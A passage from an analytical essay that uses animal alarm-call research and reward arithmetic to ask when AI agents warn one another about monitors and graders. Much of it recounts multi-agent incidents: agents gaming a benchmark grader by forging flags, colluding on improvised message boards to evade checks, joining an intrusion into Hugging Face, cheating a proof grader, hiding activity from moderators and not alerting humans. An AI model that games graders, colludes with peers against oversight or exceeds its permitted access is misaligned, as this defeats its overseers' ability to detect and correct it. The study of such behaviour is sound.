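The deceptive signals appeared only among unrelated robots under individual selection. In all 20 of those runs, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, and in 17 the others still tended to approach the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the deception began with an honest cue. Early robots lit up at random and crowded around the food, so the brightest spot was usually near the food. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away.

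Light near the poison is the closest signal here to a warning. Among clones under colony selection, it worked less well than light near the food, with an average score of 197.0 against 259.6. It also depended on both relatedness and colony selection. Where this kind of signal evolved, clones under colony selection gave it 82.3% of the time when they detected the poison, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. These averages come from only a few runs each, but they suggest that relatedness alone produced a fairly weak warning.

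None of these signals concerned an overseer. Poison can't see the light or penalise the robot that switches it on, so the experiment is evidence only about the weight on others (w), not about how much a signaller loses by being overheard.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, studied the range of relatedness between strangers and clones. They used individual selection throughout and evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, with 100 groups of eight robots in each population. Their reliability index was 0 if blue light gave no information about the direction of the food and 1 if it always indicated the direction. Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). Among robots that couldn't see blue light, relatedness and performance were not significantly correlated,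 so relatedness improved performance through the signals.

How often the robots lit up was a poor guide to how useful the light was. Frequency didn't change significantly with relatedness, but populations that signalled more performed better when the robots were clones and worse when they were unrelated. An overseer that counts the messages on a board could misjudge their usefulness in the same way.

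Robots with conflicting interests can also evolve to stop signalling. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), 100 groups of ten unrelated robots evolved under individual selection for 500 generations, in 20 separate runs. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell, as robots stopped lighting up where they fed. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food.

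The information never fell to zero, though, and 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time they were at the food. As the light became less informative, other robots paid less attention to it, so lighting up near the food attracted fewer competitors and selection against lighting up there weakened. Competing AI agents might likewise leave some useful cues about a monitor in their behaviour, because cues that few others act on do little harm to the agent that leaves them.

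Other experiments fit the same pattern. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that altruism in foraging robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits, as Hamilton's rule predicts. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports that chemical signalling in bacteria declined as researchers lowered relatedness.

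### One warning under different scoring rules

In the earlier ten-listener case, a warning lowers the caller's score by 3 points and raises each listener's by 1. The table shows how much credit the warning would get under six scoring rules if a grader scored all eleven agents and nothing else differed between them.

| Scoring rule | Credit for the warning | Weight on each listener (w) |
|---|---|---|
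| Each agent gets its own score | −3 | 0 |
| Each agent gets its own score minus the average of the eleven | −3.64 | −0.1 |
| The same, but with the average taken over eight groups of eleven | −3.08 | −0.01 |
| Every agent gets the team's total | +7 | 1 |
| Every agent gets the team's average | +0.64 | 1 |
| The developer keeps whichever model's copies have the highest total | +7 | 1 |

The second and third rows show group-relative scoring, in which training rewards each attempt by how far it beats its group's average. The warning raises the total by 7 points, so the average of the eleven rises by 7/11. Subtracting that rise from the caller's loss of 3 points gives −3 − 7/11, or about −3.64. Each listener gets 1 − 7/11, or about +0.36. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes these figures −3.16 and +0.32.

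The weight on listeners is negative here because their gains raise the average that the grader compares the caller's score with. The effect is smaller when most of the comparison group never heard the warning, as in the third row.

Group-relative scoring can also favour warnings if it compares whole teams. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) had eight separate teams attempt each problem. Every member of a team got the same reward, measured against the average of the eight teams. If only one team had a warning, worth 7 points in total, the caller would get 7 − 7/8, or about +6.13.

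Some developers mix the two kinds of reward. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds an agent's local reward to a team reward multiplied by a weight, α. In its example, one agent writes code and another tests it, and the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. With the eleven agents, warning raises the agent's total reward if 7α exceeds 3, which requires α to be above 0.43. But if the team reward is averaged over the agents, α would have to be above 4.7, and the threshold would grow with the size of the team.

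Even a pure team reward may give a warning little credit. Jha and colleagues count a team as successful if at least one agent gets the right answer. If a warning raises each of ten listeners' chance of success from 30% to 50%, the average number of successful listeners rises from three to five. But the chance that at least one succeeds rises only from 97.2% to 99.9%, so the team's reward hardly changes.

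### Why identical weights are not enough

The first objection to the kinship view was that, even if the caller and listener are copies of each other, the listener's gain strengthens the caller's habit of warning only if the caller's score includes that gain. This is because of how training assigns credit.

The usual method for language models is policy-gradient training. After an attempt, the training software has a transcript of what each agent read and wrote. The update makes the text an agent wrote more probable if the attempt scored well and less probable if it scored badly. What the agent read affects how it responds, but the update doesn't train the agent to write that text itself. Jha and colleagues exclude received messages from training in this way, as do Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) in *Avalon-M1*.

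A warning therefore gets its credit from the caller's transcript alone, and under individual scoring that credit is −3.

The listeners' updates could even discourage warnings. If a listener reads the board, posts nothing and scores well, training on that transcript may make silence more likely.

The robots' genes worked like the ground squirrels'. A robot that reached the food with the help of a clone's light could pass on its own genes for lighting up, which were the same as the clone's. Signals could therefore evolve among clones even when the researchers selected individuals.

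The nearest equivalent for language models is a developer that trains several candidate models, runs each as a team of copies and keeps the model whose team has the highest total score. Here the comparison with a clone holds, and a warning is credited with its full +7. But developers choose between finished models far less often than they update one. If every update has weakened the habit of warning, the final candidates may hardly differ in how often they warn, and choosing between them will then do little to favor warning.

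Agents can also share a reward without sharing weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares ways of training teams, one of which gives every agent the same outcome reward but allows each to be a separate model. Separate models would not be kin in the way clones are, yet w would be 1. Shared weights are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for training to favour warnings.

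### Could posting spread along with reading?

Defenders of the kinship view can reply that rewarding listeners for reading warnings could also make the model post more of them, and that this side effect might be enough. This is a hypothesis, but simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect would have to be.

Let s be the amount by which posting grows when training strengthens reading by one unit. Ten listeners that gain 1 point each then add 10s to posting, while the caller's own result takes away 3. Posting spreads if

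**10 × s > 3**

or s > 0.3. This is the same threshold as for w in the earlier ten-listener case, so the side effect can stand in for kinship.

Under group-relative scoring, s would have to be much larger. The credits within a group always add up to zero, so the listeners' combined +3.64 offsets the caller's −3.64. Posting would therefore spread only if s were above 1, meaning that rewarding agents for reading strengthened posting more than it strengthened reading.

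The 2009 robot experiment is some evidence against the hypothesis. The robots evolved to approach blue light and then to stop producing it near food. But different genes controlled responding to the light and producing it, so one could easily change without the other. These two abilities probably overlap more in a language model.

Jha and colleagues tested this more directly by training teams of four copies of a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters). Each copy received a private number, and a team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. The agents could message one another and choose when to read their messages. In one version, all four agents were rewarded when any of them submitted a correct list. In the other, each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, so it gained nothing by telling the others its number.

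| After 200 updates | Shared reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that succeeded (under 2% before training) | 93% | 13% |
| Agents that read messages before first sending one (about 20% early in training) | 0.4% | 48% |

With individual rewards, agents read first more often, but sending did not spread. The share of teams in which at least one agent sent nothing rose from 55% to 85%. Agents still sent some messages, and late in training about a quarter of these were only requests for another agent's number. A request can benefit the agent that sends it, so this fits the second view, that agents communicate when it benefits them directly.

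Sending a number in a message of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) would have lowered the sender's reward by less than a thousandth. The scoring may have discouraged sharing more than this penalty did. It compared each agent with the average of all 32 agents attempting the same problem, including its own teammates, so helping one teammate to a correct answer raised that average by about 0.03. The "individual" reward therefore gave a slightly negative weight to teammates' success.

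In the second task, four copies of a slightly larger model searched a maze of 391 rooms, and any of them could find the exit alone. Unlike in the first task, individual rewards worked as well as shared ones, with a success rate of 91% for individual rewards and 90% for shared. Four copies of a model that had trained alone together succeeded 80% of the time.

Jha and colleagues explain this by noting that teammates' reports help each agent earn its own reward. This better explains why agents would read the reports than why they would send them. The episode ended when the first agent reached the exit, and only that agent earned the reward, so a helpful report could help a rival win it. Some messages may have benefited the sender directly, since an agent that announces which branch it is taking may keep rivals out of it. The agents may also have sent reports out of habit, because before the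 reinforcement learning began they had learned from demonstrations in which explorers shared their findings. The agents with private numbers had no demonstrations.

If habit is the explanation, it supports the fourth view, that agents warn because they have learned to imitate people who do. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) also fits that view. Its agents communicated over a shared channel without collaborative roles or instructions to communicate or cooperate. Their communication didn't depend on a team reward in the experiment, although earlier training could have encouraged it.

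The number task is evidence against the idea that learning to read messages automatically leads agents to post them, but it isn't conclusive for warnings. The models were tiny, the researchers trained each version only once, and a larger model might generalise differently. Every agent could also both read and send, so the rewards for sending could hide any effect that learning to read had on sending. In a cleaner test, scripted agents would post all the warnings while a model learned only to read and heed them. Researchers would then place the model where it could discover a monitor before the other agents did. If it posted warnings more often than before this training, then learning to read them would have made it more likely to post them, even without a reward for posting.

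### When the whole team shares the reward

Zarov and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to work as an organisation. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others as specialists. They gave every token the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward, regardless of which copy wrote it, so w is 1.

During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. We'd expect this if a shared reward favours helping, but the researchers didn't train a comparison model with individual rewards. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, and this penalty could also have encouraged teamwork.

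The helpfulness didn't extend to every situation. The researchers tested the model in a game where players can put tokens into a common pool. Halfway through training, average contributions peaked at 81% of the players' tokens, then fell to 31% and recovered only to about 50%. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. So a shared reward during training doesn't guarantee that agents will make sacrifices for each other when the reward is no longer shared.

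Agents also became less likely to report problems to people. In one simulated test, agents kept refusing when other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, but the share of runs in which any agent told the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Reports also fell sharply in a second scenario, about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about an unsafe product, they fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they didn't test this explanation. The scenarios didn't measure whether agents warned one another.

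When agents share a reward, each agent's credit depends partly on the others' luck, which makes the effect of a warning harder to detect. Suppose the scores of a team's eleven agents vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. To detect the caller's loss of 3 points at two standard errors, a researcher would need about 23 attempts with a warning and 23 without. Detecting the team's gain of 7 points would take about 45 teams with a warning and 45 without. Training faces a similar problem, so it may take longer to strengthen a useful warning under a team reward than to remove one under individual scoring.

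Zarov and colleagues write that the developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, avoided this problem by training only the agent that coordinates the others. The developers kept its subordinates' weights fixed because they found it unclear which agent deserved credit. Team rewards could then teach the coordinator to warn its subordinates, but would teach the subordinates nothing about warning.

A developer can instead estimate what each agent adds. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) credited each agent with the estimated difference between the team's result and its result without that agent's contribution. In teams of nine, agents trained this way learned faster than those with a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The team would be 7 points worse off without the warning, so an accurate estimate would still give it +7, but with less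 noise from the other agents' results.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards messages directly. An agent earns a reward for information that helps its teammates identify the correct option, and receives a small penalty for each statement. Listeners earn a separate reward for using what they hear. Repeating known information earns nothing, so this rule would favour giving a useful warning once over repeating it.

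These methods make it possible to repeat the 2007 robot experiment with language models. Researchers could add a monitor to the task, train agents with each combination of shared or separate weights and individual or team rewards, and record how often the agents warn one another before and after training. If shared weights are enough to produce warnings, warnings should increase among copies of a model that are rewarded individually. If warnings depend instead on how credit is assigned, they should decline among those copies and increase among unrelated models that share a team reward.

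## What AI agents did when they found one another in 2026

Three episodes in 2026 come closest to field observations of AI agents warning one another: the July break-in at Hugging Face, the swarm on the German wiki, and a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Nobody designed them to test warnings, so nobody varied who shared a reward or who could read the messages. But the records give some idea of which agents gave warnings, who received them, and what the senders gave up by warning others.

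### How isolated agents came to share a board

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that only a successful attack should reveal. Each task allows the agent to use only one particular flaw, and some tasks seem impossible to solve that way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so most of the agents there were probably stuck.

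OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but the agents installed software through a shared service. METR found that they could notice traces of each other's installations there before any of them had tried to communicate. These traces were cues, and some agents then began leaving messages on purpose. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

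The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its own task was impossible, and it opened the board by asking whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A request mainly benefits the agent that makes it, but over the whole period, messages that shared information, ideas or replies outnumbered questions and requests by nearly two to one.

Imitation can't explain how the July boards started. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier board, so new agents could no longer see it and imitate it. Agents still started at least two new boards on July 8, about five hours apart, and the founder of the later one didn't know about the other.

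Personal mailboxes have a similar history. One agent set up a mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently on its own. The first clear case of copying that METR found came later, when an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and adopted the format. These findings are about messages in general, but they suggest that wiping a board wouldn't reliably stop agents from warning one another.

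### Warnings about the grader

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without carrying out the attack. The paper describing ExploitGym had also led them to expect that a grader would search their records. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

METR describes one such warning. An agent known on the board as DUPB, which had not yet seen its flag, asked whether a technique another agent had just announced could fool the grader. The other agent said it could, but told DUPB not to try it yet because a failed attempt might expose DUPB to the flag.

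The caller gave this warning in one short message, which also asked DUPB to help with the next step, so the caller may have had a use for an agent that could still pass. If so, direct benefit to the caller would partly explain the warning, as with a bird's warning to its mate.

OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. For an agent with an impossible task, that was the only way to pass, and heeding the warning meant not doing it. The true benefit to such a listener in the calling condition was therefore negative.

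The grader could have read these warnings, because every message the agents posted went into the record they expected it to search. METR's account suggests that they posted the warnings anyway because they thought the grader would probably look for the first mention of the flag. They also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a grader with the full record could have read that too. So they seem to have been cautious only about what they thought the grader was looking for.

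### Warnings about crashes and lost access

Agents warned one another about technical dangers in much the same way. On July 9, one agent urged another to test whether it could force its own computing environment to restart. The second agent announced the test and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, other agents took its silence as a cue and posted increasingly firm warnings not to repeat the test. METR found that the second agent's record ends right after the test.

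That evening, an agent told others to stop a different experiment because the volunteers had all gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR couldn't confirm that the experiment had stopped them.

Warnings about crashes are weak evidence that agents would help one another evade oversight, but they show that an agent needs no special habit to warn others about a grader. An agent that already warns others about anything that might end their runs or spoil their results would also warn them about a grader that might do either.

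When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, one agent posted to the board that a stolen credential no longer worked. This was news of a defender's countermeasure, but the agent reported it as a technical fact. Another agent guessed that an error came from an overloaded server and decided to wait.

### What agents gave up for the others

The agents were trying to learn how the grader worked, but they could not easily observe it because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Some agents that had nearly used up their limited computation budgets therefore arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had finished.

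This could interfere with the grading and make the sender fail, and the sender would never see the result. One agent noted that "board helps others but we don't need", then decided to do it anyway. Many attempts failed, but a few reports arrived, and one revealed a detail of how the grader started.

An agent that expects to fail may sacrifice less than it appears to. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and an agent thinks it has only a 2% chance of passing. By risking its whole task, it gives up at most 0.02 points on average. If the information raises the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, they gain 3 points in total on average. The calling condition is then met if w, the weight on others, exceeds 0.007. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need w above 0.17.

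Agents that recruited volunteers made much the same argument. One told a reluctant agent that it was already poisoned and so had "NO scoring value loss", while the information could save hundreds. The recruiters looked mainly for agents with little budget left, but they also persuaded one with a very large budget. That agent hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

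Other agents considered their own scores. The agent that had first proposed these reports planned a more ambitious one for its own submission, then deleted it minutes before finishing. It put the risk of spoiling its own task at perhaps more than 20%. It also thought the experiment would add little to the information already on the board, so we can't infer from the deletion how much it valued the others' success.

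METR did not notice agents free-riding by working on their own tasks while pushing shared work onto others. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a few stuck to those tasks. Agents rarely made explicit trades, offering help only if the other agent helped in return.

This doesn't settle whether the volunteer's dilemma affected warnings, because an unsent warning is much harder to find in a record than a refusal to share work.

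METR also had AI agents examine the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when it drew the most recruits. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
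| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software under attack | 25 |
| Help peers or return a favour | 21 |

Helping peers was the least common reason for the attack, but what the agents hoped to learn about the grader would have been useful to every agent on the board. An agent could therefore help the others by pursuing its own goal, so the attack is poor evidence of which it preferred. The reports from agents that were about to stop are better evidence, because those agents could gain nothing by sending them.

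### Whom the agents didn't tell

METR searched the agents' records for any attempt to alert a human to the cheating or the attack. It found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but no case in which an agent tried. According to the AI agents that summarised these cases, some of the agents thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. One agent noticed a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the message board. Another judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

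The agents often reasoned about how to get past OpenAI's and Hugging Face's automated checks, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. OpenAI's review also found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

In a possible exception, an agent considered keeping a method off the board for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch". It seems to have worried that if many agents used the method at once, somebody would notice and fix the flaw. The calling condition should include this risk under c, because a caller can lose something it values when its listeners respond too visibly, even if the overseer never reads the message.

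METR describes the evasion it saw as fairly short-sighted, since agents mostly worked around checks that would have blocked their next step. This may explain why their warnings were about the grader, which they believed could stop them from passing, rather than about people at OpenAI, who hadn't visibly interfered.

OpenAI's staff had noticed an earlier board on June 27, when they traced unusual network activity to agents using the shared service as an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run, so posting carried no actual penalty at that point.

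### How far to trust the July record

METR had unusually good access, but six days on site wasn't long enough for people to read the roughly 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. METR left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that it sometimes took a while to catch. It found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, and it couldn't rule out that the readers had misled it. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. If models do tend to protect their peers, the agents reading the records had an opportunity to do so.

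OpenAI let METR quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR paraphrased the rest. OpenAI could also redact material, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text.

The choice of records matters more for judging how common warnings are. OpenAI selected most of the records by searching for agents that had interacted with the main board, so they cover most of what happened there but leave out the much larger number of agents that never found it. For example, the 90% of active board members who quickly joined the attack had already spent hours on the board, so that figure can't be used as the rate for agents in general.

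METR also couldn't see how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the investigation's scope. An agent that rarely writes about avoiding people may still be avoiding them, so the rarity of such reasoning is weaker evidence about what influenced the agents than about what they wrote.

### The notice on the German wiki

The June 19 notice about deleted pages is the closest thing to an alarm call in these records. As Willison quotes it, the notice gave the time of the observation, then "If this page vanishes, try" and the name of the backup. That name began with three Zs, so a moderator working alphabetically would reach it late. Any agent that opened the original page while it was still up could read the message.

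The agent doesn't seem to have given up much by posting the notice. It took one edit, and the moderator could delete pages but couldn't lower an agent's score. The agent may also have gained from the warning. Agents were using these pages to trade answers during their timed tasks, so one that still had questions left would benefit if the page survived. In that respect, the page was a shared resource like the answer file in the earlier example.

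The timing is consistent with this, though it proves little. collusion.wiki dates the agents' first successful edit to May 24, when they were posting lists of links. Willison reports that a moderator first cleaned up on June 2. The agents began messaging each other directly on June 16 and made about 13,000 edits over the following week. The notice appeared three days into that week, when losing a page would have mattered more, but more agents were also around to notice a deletion.

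Visits to the wiki from network addresses linked to OpenAI, the agents' actual overseer, began on June 21. The agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a short burst in early July. The site publishes its visitors' addresses, so an agent could in principle have noticed the visits, but collusion.wiki's timeline lists no warning about them. A missing page is easier to notice than a visit and, unlike a visit, interferes with the agent's task.

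Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki agents also shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, whereas the agents in the July incident rarely wrote about avoiding people. Both cases fit the idea that agents respond to whichever check is obstructing them, because a person was removing the wiki agents' pages, while the July agents expected an automated grader to fail them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that some posts preserved information in case individual agents were shut down, which could help only the agents that remained.

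We have no access to the wiki agents' reasoning, so we can't tell whether the caller meant to help others, protect its own answers or continue a pattern it had seen on the site. We also don't know whether any agent used the backup because of the notice. And we can't conclude from one notice that such messages persist because of their effect on listeners.

The known record is probably also incomplete. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Those sites could contain more warnings, or long periods in which moderators deleted pages and no agent warned the others. Such periods would be just as useful as warnings for estimating how often agents warn.

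### Cheats and whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm

In the DeepMind run, agents had an approved place to talk and a way to complain. tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. According to Clark, the agents could share information through a public bulletin board, private messages, and a library that automatically published every successful proof. They could also report bugs or grievances to the organisers. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

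The agents had solved 37 problems when, 57 minutes into the run, one agent found a flaw in the automated grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm "solved" the other 34. The cheating began when the agents reached harder open conjectures, according to a passage from the paper that skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The July agents had also cheated when they got stuck.

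Nine agents used the flaw without hesitation, and five used it after first holding back. Another 24 refused and tried to counter the cheating, while 62 never learned of it. Of the 38 that knew, 63% opposed it.

The library helped the cheating spread without any agent recommending it. When a fake proof passed and appeared there, other agents could see how it was done and that it had gone unpunished. Some concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. A published fake was therefore the opposite of a warning, a cue that the grader monitoring them was not catching anyone. Agents later passed the method on deliberately, in private messages.

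The whistleblowers went to both their peers and the organisers. One, prover-beta, alerted other agents privately, filed formal reports and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Another posted its protest on the public board. Some agents that hesitated and then cheated also sent in technical reports, during the same run, on the flaw they had exploited.

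These reports may have been partly self-interested. Once an agent solved a problem, honestly or not, the problem left the pool, so each agent that cheated took an opportunity from the others. One whistleblower asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems, which could have given it another chance to score. Prover-beta's boycott is harder to explain this way, although there may have been few problems left for it to solve.

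Clark doesn't describe any agent warning the cheats that others had reported them. Such a warning would have been little use, because nobody was monitoring the complaints in real time. The run also ended quickly, and most of the swarm didn't know there was anything to report or hide.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that this was a case study and wasn't designed to test for cheating. The percentages come from one run in which the agents influenced one another, so they are much less reliable than results from 100 separate trials. They might have been very different if the flaw had been discovered later or the library had been slower to publish.

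At least 24 of the 100 DeepMind agents opposed the cheating, while METR found no attempt to alert a human in about 1,300 records from July. The DeepMind agents had a place to send complaints, an explicit ban on cheating, and rivals whose cheating harmed them. Most of the July agents on the board believed their tasks were impossible and expected to share in whatever the cheating produced. Any of these differences, or the difference between the models, could explain the contrast.

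### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI's report contains the best evidence that training shaped how the agents communicated. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the service began to find such notes, and over time the notes became a message board.

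OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised another way to communicate while that tool was switched off. Often, an agent had first written something into shared storage as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Many animal signals probably began the same way, as cues.

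According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents first generalised the behaviour from using the collaboration tool, since working with other agents helps when that tool is available.

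These findings make it hard to argue that the July agents worked out the whole practice on the spot. The law firm Steptoe points out that the model that rebuilt the board in July was trained while the original board existed. This also weakens the evidence from the July 6 wipe, which erased the board's messages but didn't change the model's weights.

The findings don't show that training selected for warnings. OpenAI measured communication in general, and its example message offers one answer and asks for another, which could benefit the sender directly. To test whether training favoured warnings, OpenAI would need to identify attempts in which an agent gave a warning and check whether they scored better than similar attempts without one. A comparison run in which messages couldn't improve any score would also help, since a model may communicate more elaborately just because it is becoming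 more capable.

Anthropic's models have done this as well as OpenAI's. Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a message board and left instructions for later agents. Both developers' models could have picked up the behavior from human text or from similar kinds of training.

### How the four views fare

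The table compares the main observations with the four views of where warnings come from.

| Observation | Shared weights | Direct benefit | Whether the overseer can hear | No selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July agents warned newcomers in records they expected the grader to read | Fits | Fits if the caller had a use for the newcomers | Counts against | Fits |
| Agents arranged to inform others after their own runs had ended | Fits | Counts against | No bearing | Fits |
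| A wiki agent announced a backup page | Fits | Fits | No bearing | Fits |
| Copies of Gemini reported other copies | Counts against | Fits | No bearing | Fits |
| No July agent alerted a person | Fits | Fits | No bearing | Counts against general helpfulness, but not role-play |
| Serious improvised communication rose during training | No bearing | Fits | No bearing | Counts against imitation alone |

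Most observations fit several views, so the exceptions are the most useful part of the table.

The DeepMind run is evidence against the view that agents warn others that share their weights. In that run, 24 copies tried to stop other copies from cheating. If each copy had valued the others' success as much as its own, it would have gained nothing by taking credit from one copy so that another could earn it. The 24 may have cared about the rules rather than credit, but if so, sharing weights with the cheaters didn't override that concern.

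The July board was also mostly one model. About 95% of its agents ran OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. But agents usually named themselves after their tasks, and some formed teams with what they called "exact duplicates", meaning agents with the same task. Having the same task gave them a shared interest, so these teams are at least as consistent with direct benefit as with kinship. METR's figures don't separate help within a model from help between models, so they can't be used to test for kinship.

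Shared weights may also make copies act alike and understand one another more easily. Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising during a run might correlate across instances. If copies reason alike in similar circumstances, many could reach the same decision without valuing one another. METR observed that agents seemed to understand terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Listeners might therefore understand a copy's warning more easily, which would raise the benefit to each of them without changing w.

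Direct benefit explains how the boards began, why a wiki agent would protect its page and why honest mathematicians would report cheats. It can't explain why an agent would send information that would arrive only after it had stopped running. Those agents must have given some weight to the other agents' interests, followed a habit or yielded to pressure from recruiters. So little was at stake that a very slight weight would have been enough.

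The evidence is mixed for the third view, that warnings depend on whether the overseer can hear them. Agents did try to hide evidence from the check they feared, which supports the view, but they also discussed their cheating in messages that would appear in the same record. The view can fit both findings only if warnings depend on whether the agent expects the monitor to react to a message, rather than on whether the monitor can read it. The episodes can't test this version properly, because no group of agents knew that someone would read and penalise their warnings.

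The evidence counts least against the idea that agents need no selection to start warning, partly because that idea predicts so little. If general helpfulness were the only cause, at least a few July agents would have tried to alert someone at Hugging Face, so the agents' sense of whom they were working with must also have mattered. Instructions may strongly affect that sense. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't measure warnings in that test, but it could repeat the comparison with a shared board and count the warnings.

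## Can listeners trust a warning?

A warning achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. If most warnings are false, listeners may do better to ignore them all, and callers then have no reason to give any. An overseer could therefore weaken warnings by making them unreliable, even if it never reads or penalises one.

### When a listener should react

Suppose a warning has a chance p of being true. Reacting costs the listener f, such as lost feeding time, whether or not the danger is real. Ignoring the warning costs nothing if it is false and L if it is true, which averages p × L. If reacting gives complete protection, the listener should react when

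**p > f/L**

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this rule to explain why panic and other bodily defences often occur when there is no danger. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary.

With f = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.1, so listeners should tolerate up to nine false alarms for each true one. If reacting prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.2 and they should tolerate up to four.

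A caller that makes many mistakes can still be useful to listeners that face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. In Turner and colleagues' model of eavesdropping, a highly vulnerable species gives alarm calls even when the evidence of danger is weak. It makes more errors in total but misses fewer dangers, which is the more harmful error, and this suits listeners that are just as vulnerable. Similarly, agents that all face a heavy penalty should prefer a lookout that warns on weak evidence to one that waits for stronger evidence.

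In the same model, very frequent danger can favour ignoring alarms, because an animal that keeps fleeing can't feed. An AI agent with a deadline has a similar problem, since each interruption leaves less time for its task.

### Birds that steal with false alarms

Fork-tailed drongos, African birds, spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, including meerkats and pied babblers. They give honest alarm calls when they see a predator. But when an animal they are following finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food once the animal has fled. Drongos get 23% of their food, by weight, through theft.

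*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 alarm calls. Of the 51 types of call that drongos use in false alarms, 45 imitate other species.

The researchers tested whether this variety helps by giving food to 22 babblers and playing each of them three alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three were the same, the babblers' reactions became shorter. When the third was of a different type, they reacted for about as long as they had at first.

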